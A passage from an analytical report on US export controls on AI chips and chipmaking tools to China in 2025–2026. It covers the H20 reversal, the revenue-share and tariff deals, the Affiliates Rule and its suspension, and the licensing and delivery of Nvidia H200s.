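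Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. On 15 July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on television. According to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025), he wanted to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", and said the chip was only Nvidia's "fourth best". The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors* reports that he also tied the decision to the trade deal on rare earth magnets. The news service MNI reported that Bessent called the decision part of a "mosaic" in the talks with Beijing.

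The official reasons over these months were as follows.

| Date (2025) | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Notice to Nvidia | The H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| 11 June | Bessent | The H20 control showed that chips were not up for trade |
| 15 July | Lutnick | Sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology, and were part of the magnet deal |
| 15 July | Bessent | The sales were part of a wider negotiation |
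| 13 August | Bessent | The H20 raised no national security issue |

The technical facts behind the April decision had not changed by July. The H20 had the same memory and link speed, and 2,700 of them still met BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Nvidia was already selling better chips elsewhere in April, so the H20 had been "fourth best" then too. A large rise in Huawei's output might have justified a change, but the US government still expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China that year, while Chinese orders for H20s exceeded one million.

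The trade dispute had changed. According to Rhodium, China responded to the warning about Ascend chips by restricting licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. Officials now said for the first time that they had always intended the ban as leverage in negotiations. If so, the supercomputer reason given in April was at best incomplete, and Bessent had misdescribed the control to the Senate in June. If not, the administration gave up a security measure in exchange for magnets. The date of the ban fits the officials' account better, but they had an obvious incentive to present a retreat as a plan.

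Nvidia's argument also played a part. Huang argued that American chips were good enough to win Chinese customers in open competition, so export limits mainly protected Huawei. Rhodium found that administration officials repeated this argument. It has merit, because Nvidia's software was much easier to use than Huawei's and a protected home market would help Huawei improve. Huang also had billions of dollars a quarter at stake. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, preferred to trace exported chips through physical audits rather than tracking features built into the chips. Audits could in principle have addressed the April concern about diversion to supercomputers, but BIS needs Beijing's permission to inspect sites in China.

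The July position fits its row of the grid better than the April position fits its own, because the administration did not loosen the limits on chipmaking tools when it allowed H20 sales. Keeping China dependent on American chips makes sense only if Chinese fabs cannot soon produce rival chips. Rhodium expected the tool controls to stay for this reason, and noted that a company competing with Huawei would want them to. The July combination of chip and tool policy was workable, but it differed from the one three months earlier.

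### Objections from both parties

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected within days. In the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), he argued that Lutnick should have compared the H20 with the chips China could make in quantity, which were far worse, rather than with other American chips. Moolenaar proposed a "floating technical benchmark" set just above China's current capability. Lutnick's position was similar, since he also spoke of staying one step ahead of what the Chinese could build, but the two disagreed about how large a step the H20 was.

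On 28 July the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter in which twenty former officials and policy experts asked Lutnick to restore the ban. The signers included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a former Defense Department official who served under Obama. They expected the Chinese military to use models running on H20s. They also argued that every H20 used scarce production and packaging capacity that could go to chips for American buyers, which was a fair point about new production but not about the stock Nvidia had just written off. Finally, they warned that if Washington relaxed one control under pressure, it would lose credibility and China would ask for more, as might other countries that needed licences.

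Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote that Lutnick's and Bessent's talk of a "negotiating chip" contradicted sworn testimony by Kessler (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*, 2025). They cited a *New York Times* report that Trump had reversed the policy while meeting Huang, without consulting the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy, whose departments normally decide on licences. Five Democratic senators, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, warned in a separate letter that the chips would advance China's AI.

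### Fifteen percent of sales

Early in August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips, and that no American company had ever agreed to such terms for export licences. At $12,000 a chip, the government's share would be $1,800. Trump confirmed "a little deal" on 11 August and said he had first wanted 20 percent (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s unprecedented, potentially unconstitutional deal with Nvidia and AMD, explained*). His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the deal's legality was "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware.

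Lawyers raised three objections, and Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, sets out all of them.

- **The ban on licence fees.** The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. The government could reply that the payment was a separate agreement with the companies, but Thea Kendler, a former export control official, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even then.
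- **Congress's power to tax.** The Supreme Court lets agencies charge for the cost of a service but treats charges that raise general revenue as taxes, which only Congress can authorise. Trump had said that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something", which doesn't sound like recovering the cost of paperwork.
- **The Export Clause.** The Constitution bars taxes on goods "exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports even though Congress had approved it. A charge set as a share of sales looks even more like a tax. But H20s ship from Taiwan, and the court has never settled whether the clause covers goods that do not leave from American soil.

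The statutory ban on fees is the simplest of these for the H20, because it doesn't depend on where the chips are shipped from. Dong thinks rival chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers could all claim enough harm to sue.

The payment is also hard to reconcile with a security purpose. If 2,700 H20s in one building endanger the United States, Nvidia's payment of $1,800 on each does not reduce the danger. If the chips are harmless, as Bessent argued on 13 August in an interview reported by Export Compliance Daily, there was little reason to require a licence. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reports that he presented the arrangement as a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries, a description that fits a source of revenue.

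On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had voiced an "expectation" that the government would receive 15 percent of revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had received some licences but shipped nothing under them, so the question of payment was still theoretical.

### Beijing discourages purchases

Chinese companies had been eager to buy the H20, but their government discouraged it. At the end of July, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. By 12 August Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid it, according to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service. In September the regulator in effect blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Rhodium had already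 noted that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, though the authorities could choose not to enforce them.

Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July and left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter. According to an AlphaStreet transcript, Kress thought sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible if the geopolitical problems eased. Before the ban, Nvidia had expected to sell about $8 billion of H20s in a single quarter.

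Lutnick's argument assumed that Chinese developers would decide which chips to use. He was probably right about the developers, who had ordered $16 billion worth of chips and had invested years of work in Nvidia's software. But the Chinese state could overrule them, and the April ban had given it a reason to by showing that Washington could cut off supplies overnight. Rhodium added that selling China chips slightly better than those it could make would give Beijing another reason to support Huawei, since each Chinese advance would oblige Washington to offer something better.

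Beijing may not have meant to refuse American chips for good. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing might be using the security complaint to obtain technical disclosures and more advanced chips, such as the version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design then planned for China. Beijing was also reportedly pressing Washington to relax the limits on high-bandwidth memory. Huawei needed that memory for its Ascend chips, so relaxing the limits would have helped China replace Nvidia's H20.

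## May to November 2025: design software, foreign-owned fabs in China and the trade truce

While officials banned and then allowed the H20, BIS also kept changing its rules on chipmaking in China. In May it limited sales of chip-design software, then lifted the limits in July, both because of the trade dispute with China. In August it announced an end to the exemptions that let some foreign-owned fabs in China receive American tools freely. In September it extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms, but suspended the change after six weeks because of trade talks. The August and September measures addressed real weaknesses in the tool controls.

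### Letters to the software companies

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and test circuits before a fab makes them. In late May 2025, BIS wrote to the main suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany, that they now needed a licence to sell to China. Cadence's letter, dated 23 May, covered two control-list categories of software and technology, 3D991 and 3E991. The licence requirement applied if any party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military end user elsewhere. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May, shortly after publishing quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts the same day.

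BIS had used the same legal method for the H20 in April, notifying one company instead of publishing a rule. Such letters had traditionally named particular buyers. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), the software letters were new because they treated all of China as a diversion risk. Software already installed in China kept working, but the suppliers needed a licence to send updates or patches. The requirement applied only to companies that received letters.

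BIS's stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that the software would serve a military purpose, and there was some evidence for it. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission, according to the Justice Department. BIS counted 56 violations between 2015 and 2020, in which Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. These sales were already illegal because the university had been on the Entity List since February 2015. But requiring a licence for every Chinese buyer would have made aliases less useful, so a country-wide rule was defensible on security grounds.

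But officials hardly defended it that way. On 11 June Lutnick said on television that China had restricted rare earth magnets and that the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally" (TTNews, *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*). Two weeks later he called the limits "countermeasures" and promised to remove them once China delivered rare earths (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025, *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*).

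The treatment of ethane, a gas used to make plastics, supports the same conclusion. The Commerce Department restricted it at about the same time as the software, citing China's strategy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors. In June the department told energy companies that they could load ethane onto tankers and sail it to China, but could not unload it there without permission. This makes more sense as a way to hold cargo until China delivered on its side of the deal than as a way to protect national security.

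Presidents Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London the following week. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said beforehand that Washington would ease some controls as soon as the two sides shook hands, but not those on the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", such as the H20 (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). On 2 July BIS withdrew the software letters with immediate effect, and Siemens restored full access for its Chinese customers within a day or so. Less than two weeks later the administration also gave up the H20 limit.

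The software episode makes sense as bargaining. Washington gave up only measures it had imposed a few weeks earlier, and it got a Chinese commitment on minerals that American factories needed. Some advocates of tight controls told Bloomberg, whose report TTNews carried, that they were relieved the talks had spared the limits they considered vital. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, had no strong view on whether the software controls mattered for security, but he thought the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing. The episode also weakens the military-use argument for controls. The next time BIS cites an unacceptable military risk, Chinese officials have a reason to ask what Washington would want in return for lifting the control.

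### What the AI Action Plan promised on tools

On 23 July, about a week after Lutnick explained the H20 reversal, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to the plan, the United States and its allies restricted the major machines for making chips but left out many of their subsystems. The plan directed the Commerce Department to "develop new export controls on semiconductor manufacturing subsystems" (Crowell & Moring, 2025). Subsystems include vacuum pumps, power generators and gas-delivery units. A ban on selling China finished etching machines is less effective if a Chinese toolmaker can buy the components that are hardest to make and build its own machine.

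The plan also promised a strategy to "induce allies" to adopt complementary controls, according to WorldECR's *AI ‘Action Plan’ paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025). The two proposals depend on each other, because without allied controls Chinese toolmakers could still buy Japanese parts instead of American ones.

Together with the H20 decision, the plan fits a policy of selling China chips while denying it the means to make them. But BIS issued no rule on subsystems by the end of the year. In the months after the plan, BIS worked on two other weaknesses: the unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies and the exemptions for foreign-owned fabs.

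### The end of the fab exemptions

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had been able to bring American equipment into their Chinese fabs without a separate licence for each shipment, under exemptions dating from October 2022. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end these exemptions. The legal text, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed three entries from the list of approved users, effective 31 December: Samsung's fab, SK Hynix's, and a plant in Dalian still listed under Intel's name, which SK Hynix had bought. TSMC's fab in Nanjing lost its approved status on the same date.

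BIS presented the change as closing a "Biden-era loophole". It argued in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned fab in China had such a privilege and that the foreign companies would now be on a par with their competitors. BIS intended to approve licences for keeping the existing fabs running, but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology.

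The policy accepted existing production in China but tried to stop it from improving by refusing to license upgrades. That refusal mattered more than the paperwork. BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, which at 29.7 minutes each came to 495 hours, not counting the time fabs spend waiting for an answer. Memory makers compete by moving regularly to denser chips, so a plant that can replace worn parts but not upgrade will slowly lose its value.

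This aim is technical and fits the wider tool controls better than the old exemptions did, but BIS justified it more on grounds of competition than security. Kessler, the head of BIS, said the administration wanted to close loopholes "particularly those that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". American toolmakers had little to gain, since the fabs were their customers. Micron, the American rival of both Korean memory makers, was a more plausible beneficiary, though Kessler did not name any company. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, objected that Washington was acting selfishly and turning export controls into a tool.

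At the end of December, Reuters reported that the US government had given Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese fabs during 2026 (The Standard). TSMC obtained an annual licence for its Nanjing fab. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quotes a company statement that the licence let suppliers ship controlled American items to the fab without applying for their own licences. For day-to-day supplies, this is close to the arrangement TSMC had before.

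The main differences are that the permission expires every year and that BIS can attach conditions when renewing it. If BIS holds to its August statement, the fabs will keep running but gradually fall behind. If it relaxes the limit on upgrades, the revocation will have changed little except to give Washington yearly leverage over two Korean companies and one Taiwanese one. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, calls the TSMC licence a "concession to reality", because a refusal would have hurt American toolmakers and industries that rely on chips made in China. That is a good reason to keep the fabs supplied, but it also applied in August, when BIS said it would license their existing operations. The December licences were therefore less of a retreat than they looked.

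### How the Affiliates Rule counted ownership

Listed firms had always been able to sidestep the Entity List easily by setting up a new company. Under BIS's old standard, restrictions on a listed firm covered its branches in the same country, even under another name, but not legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had to find and list each subsidiary by name, and the group could then create another.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed companies together owned at least 50 percent, directly or through other firms (Federal Register, 2025). BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions, partly because many exporters already had systems for checking it. The rule also covered affiliates of certain sanctioned parties and of companies on a separate list of military users.

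BIS illustrated the calculation with imaginary companies. Company A is on the Entity List, needs a licence for every item subject to US rules and faces a presumption of denial. Company B is also listed, but it needs a licence only for items on the control list, and its applications are reviewed case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. The stricter owner's terms apply, so C also faces a presumption of denial for every item subject to US rules. The result would be the same if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35.

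C in turn owns 50 percent of Company D. Because C is now restricted, D is too, on the same terms. Once a firm reaches the threshold, all of its holdings count in full at the next link in the chain. The rule does not multiply the stakes, which would give A and B a combined economic interest of only 25 percent in D (50 percent of 50 percent).

| Case | Share that counts | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| C, owned 35% by A and 15% by B | 50% | Licence for every item, presumption of denial |
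| D, owned 50% by C | 50% | Same as C |
| C, if B held only 14% | 49% | No automatic restriction, but the seller must look for signs of diversion |

The rule moved much of the work of identifying restricted affiliates from BIS to sellers. Sellers could no longer rely on the government's screening list, because it would not name most of the affiliates. They had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise mistakes made in good faith. A seller that knew a customer had a listed shareholder, but not the size of its stake, had to find out, get a licence or find an exception. BIS allowed some transactions to continue under a temporary licence until 28 November.

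The rule also extended the foreign direct product rules for listed companies to their affiliates. Those rules included the December 2024 provisions aimed at Chinese fabs with a "Footnote 5" mark, so a new subsidiary of such a fab would face limits on some foreign-made chipmaking tools as well as American ones, though the exemption for 33 allied countries remained.

The rule did not cover subsidiaries of companies that were still off the Entity List, such as CXMT. It also did not automatically cover a company that a listed firm controlled informally or through a stake just under half. BIS told sellers to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign and asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

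BIS gave detailed reasons for the rule and developed it with the Defense, State, Energy and Treasury departments, which is much better evidence of a security motive than exists for the software letters. But the trade talks affected the rule before BIS published it. Officials had drafted a rule on subsidiaries by June and, according to TTNews, were already debating how to time it without disrupting negotiations.

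### Rare earths and the Busan agreement

On 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing also planned to review case by case any licence application involving chips at 14nm or below, or the equipment to make them. Chip factories and toolmakers around the world use rare earths, so China now threatened the supply chain that Washington was using against it.

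Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Bessent announced the US suspension in a television interview the same day, and the White House confirmed it in a fact sheet on 1 November. ArentFox Schiff (2025) pointed out that the news did not come from BIS, which had written the rule.

BIS put the suspension of the Affiliates Rule into effect on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for 42 days. In September BIS had concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American security. Its suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) did not withdraw that conclusion, offer evidence that Chinese firms had stopped using subsidiaries to avoid the list, or mention rare earths. BIS said only that it would continue to evaluate American interests during the pause, and it left the public's comments on the rule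 for later.

The notice contained two sets of amendments, one removing the rule from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and the other automatically restoring it a year later. Washington needed a new decision only to prolong the suspension. This gave it some leverage over whether China kept its side of the agreement, which it no longer had after withdrawing the software letters outright. It also gave Chinese groups a year's warning, enough time to reduce a listed company's stake in a subsidiary to 49 percent or to stock up on equipment.

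In September 2026 the two governments extended the Busan agreement to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS followed with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on 9 November, a day before the rule would have returned. The notice does not assess the diversion problem. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) also found no substantive reason in it, and linked the extension to the trade truce. BIS wrote the rule in response to an enforcement problem, but its dates have followed the trade negotiations.

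At the end of 2025, after the truce, the software letters and the Affiliates Rule were no longer in force. Oddly, the only one of the three measures still in force was the end of the fab exemptions, which applied to fabs owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

### McGuire's case for putting tools first

Ten days after the suspension began, McGuire told a House subcommittee that controls on chipmaking tools were the foundation of all the others. He pointed to China's dependence on foreign chips, of which it imported $385 billion worth in 2024, more than it spent on oil or any other good. No one can make advanced chips without American and allied tools, and he thought these machines were harder for China to copy than almost anything else. ASML's chief executive had estimated that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's best technology. McGuire argued that Washington would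 keep control over the chips, data centres and AI models that depend on those tools if the controls held, but would lose its biggest advantage if they failed.

He supported this by comparing chips' processing power. China's best AI chips had about 20 percent of the power of the best American ones, and Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans implied that the figure would fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027. These numbers show how much the lack of better tools holds back a single Chinese chip, but they overstate the gap in total computing power because Huawei can connect more chips to make up for weaker ones. How far it can do so depends on how many chips SMIC and other Chinese fabs can produce, which in turn depends on their tools.

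McGuire's recommendations went far beyond the Action Plan. Besides a country-wide ban on tools for 300mm wafers, he wanted to:

- **Suspend the exemption for 33 allied countries** until each matched American controls. Washington had used a similar approach in 2022 to build its export control coalition against Russia.
- **Stop foreign engineers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs.** An existing provision, General Prohibition 10, restricts dealings in goods that someone has exported illegally. BIS would presume that every advanced Chinese fab probably held such goods, so that anyone servicing the equipment would need a licence.
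- **Add subsidiaries to the Entity List by name.** He singled out Huawei-linked fabs, some of them across the street from listed ones, and new SMIC plants that officially make 28nm chips but that he believed were working on more advanced ones.
- **Make chip companies choose** between American and Chinese tools, by barring any fab that uses American machines from also using Chinese ones.

His list named individual subsidiaries, which the Affiliates Rule had tried to cover with an ownership threshold. It also included CXMT, which the rule would not have covered.

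Before the December 2024 rule, American toolmakers had asked for limits that bound their foreign competitors equally, and McGuire's proposal to suspend the allied exemption would give them that. But his proposed ban on 300mm tools would cost them much of their Chinese revenue, which equal treatment would not restore. The industry had also long warned that lost sales would strengthen Chinese toolmakers.

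McGuire argued in response to that warning that the machines are too complex for China to replace soon. This is convincing for lithography and the most advanced etching and deposition tools, but less so for older equipment, where Chinese toolmakers were already gaining ground. He also wanted the ban to slow China's growth in ordinary chips, where he expected its share of world output to rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. That may be a reasonable goal, but it would need a different justification from the one he gave for keeping China behind in AI.

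## December 2025 to November 2026: licensing the Nvidia H200 for China

On 8 December 2025, eighteen days after McGuire urged Congress to put tool controls first, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The United States was now letting China buy these chips while still restricting the tools needed to make them. The H20 sales agreed in July had also loosened the chip controls, but the H200, unlike the H20, is good for training large models.

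Before Trump met Xi in Busan, Nvidia had asked to sell China a cut-down version of Blackwell, its newest generation, which would have gone further than the H200. Officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio blocked this, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick then backed the H200 as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead of the United States in AI. Jensen Huang discussed it with Trump the week before the announcement.

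Trump argued that the sales would help American firms stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, predicted in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither man named a concession China had made in return, whereas officials had tied the H20 decision to rare earth magnets. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, thought the United States had received little of importance. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked to see the text of any agreement with Beijing.

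### How strong the H200 is

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times 4,800, the level at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for China.

Huawei's best chip at the time was the Ascend 910C. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary that accepts some sales but calls for tighter limits, reports that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Those ratios imply that the 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second.

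| Measure | H20 | Ascend 910C | H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 12,000 | about 15,800 | about 20,900 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 6.0 TB/s |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only 20 percent more memory bandwidth. It would therefore help a Chinese company a great deal in training new models but only a little in running finished ones. Lutnick's defence of the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip had relied partly on its weakness in training, so the same defence could not be made for the H200.

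The table shows that the H200 was a generation older than Blackwell, as officials stressed, but better than the 910C. Chinese fabs also could not make the 910C in large numbers.

### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 still needed a licence, but the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits and the H200 well under them, so BIS apparently set the ceiling to fit AMD's chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed it.

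A seller that wants the easier review has to certify several things:

- **American supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the computing power of the same chip shipped to American customers for use at home.
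- **Buyers.** The chips must not go to military, nuclear or missile uses or to firms on the Entity List. The final recipient must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China and seven other countries.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from every shipment against the specifications in the application.

BIS bases the volume limit on a chip's US sales since its release, so a chip that has sold well for two years has a large allowance. AI Frontiers estimates that the rule could permit up to 2 million sales. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, has no US sales and could not use this route. That removes the incentive to design chips just under a technical limit, a practice that had troubled BIS since the A800.

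The capacity condition is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's later decision to make more H200s. The company planned to fill its first orders from stock, but in March 2026 Huang said it was restarting H200 production. TSMC makes the H200 on the same family of processes as Blackwell. Unless some of those lines would otherwise have been idle, every new H200 for China used capacity that could have made a chip for an American buyer. The rule relies on the seller to certify that this is not happening, though BIS promised to check the certificates.

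Some of the other conditions look odd beside older policy. In April 2025 the government justified the H20 ban by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. About 3,000 H200s have enough computing power to meet BIS's definition of a supercomputer, yet the new certificate doesn't mention supercomputers. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Tencent could therefore hope for a licence to use the chips in a Shenzhen data centre but would expect a refusal for one in Singapore, even though BIS can inspect the Singapore site more easily.

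Under a further condition, recipients that rent out computing power may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s. Alibaba routinely publishes open-weight models, and BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips had trained them.

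### A tariff in place of a fee

The 15 percent payment on the H20 had faced two legal obstacles, the statutory ban on licence fees and the constitutional ban on export taxes. For the H200, the administration made the payment an import duty instead. On 14 January, Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) lists the H200 and the MI325X among the chips subject to a 25 percent tariff.

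TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the January rule, chips bound for China pass through the United States first. The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and a laboratory there must test the chips. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The importer pays the tariff when the chips enter the United States, and the laboratory tests a sample before they go on to China. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*, the detour was meant to let the government collect its share without breaking the laws against export taxes.

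The tariff falls only on chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, although the law behind it is meant to protect the country from harmful imports. Importers can normally reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation rules out such refunds. Unlike the H20 deal, the arrangement has a published legal basis, but the Congressional Research Service still considered its compliance with the fee ban debatable.

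Forkast, citing Reuters, puts the price at about $27,000 a chip, which makes the 25% tariff about $6,750. Trump described the tariff as income, saying "we're going to be making 25% on the sale of those chips".

### The argument for selling chips and denying tools

Supporters of the policy expected three benefits. Nvidia and AMD would earn money to spend on their next chips, and the Treasury would take a share. Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, which would make it harder to switch to Huawei later. Huawei would lose orders, and with them the income and customer feedback it needs to improve. The last two benefits depend on export controls on chipmaking tools, because a Huawei that could buy the best tools would eventually match the US chips on sale in China and win back the customers.

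In November 2026, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan in much the same terms, as a way to keep Chinese companies locked into American technology, slow the development of China's own chips and preserve a stable gap. It gave this as a reason for Chinese companies not to buy the chips.

Critics answer that the tool controls create a shortage of computing power in China, and that selling H200s relieves it. Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, made this case in a letter to Lutnick four days after the announcement. In his view, the controls were working and Trump was about to undo them. He cited reports that Huawei's progress had helped persuade Trump, and argued that the progress was illusory. He wrote that Huawei had obtained its best chip illegally, through shell companies buying from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that its next one would probably be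 worse because it would have to come from Chinese fabs, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he also wrote that DeepSeek had to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips to continue training.

Matt Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the sales would "supercharge" Chinese military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). That claim is hard to assess from public evidence, but the argument about shortage can be tested because it depends on whether Huawei has chips it cannot sell. If it does, an H200 takes a sale from Huawei. If Huawei already sells everything that Chinese fabs can make, an H200 adds to China's total chip supply and Huawei loses nothing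 in the short run.

The market evidence supports the critics on this point. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Buyers with enough good domestic chips would not pay that. The evidence does less to weaken the software argument, since a company can train on Nvidia chips, keep its engineers on CUDA and still buy every Ascend it can get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which need no such licence, so they still wanted Nvidia chips after four years of controls.

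As a middle course, a commentary in AI Frontiers recommends selling China only enough chips to keep American computing power at about 8 or 9 times China's. It estimates the current ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1. The chips sold would match the best that China mass-produces. Moolenaar has proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1. Either policy would give Washington a stated, measurable goal, although the commentary acknowledges that estimates of Chinese production and of smuggling vary widely.

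### Approved chips and delivered chips

For most of 2026 the United States approved far more chips than China received. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The first American licence came in February and covered "small amounts" for specific customers, according to *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026). By then Beijing had given ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek preliminary approval to buy the chips. In March Huang said Nvidia had licences and orders for many customers.

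No H200s reached Chinese buyers for months. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), another Reuters report, said in May that Washington had cleared about ten firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. One source thought an unexplained change on the American side was part of the reason.

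On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to use domestic chips for inference. This division is shrewd because it uses American chips where Chinese chips are weakest and reserves the large inference market, which Washington had hoped Nvidia would take, for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

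The committee later published the licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* compares some of the requests with the approvals:

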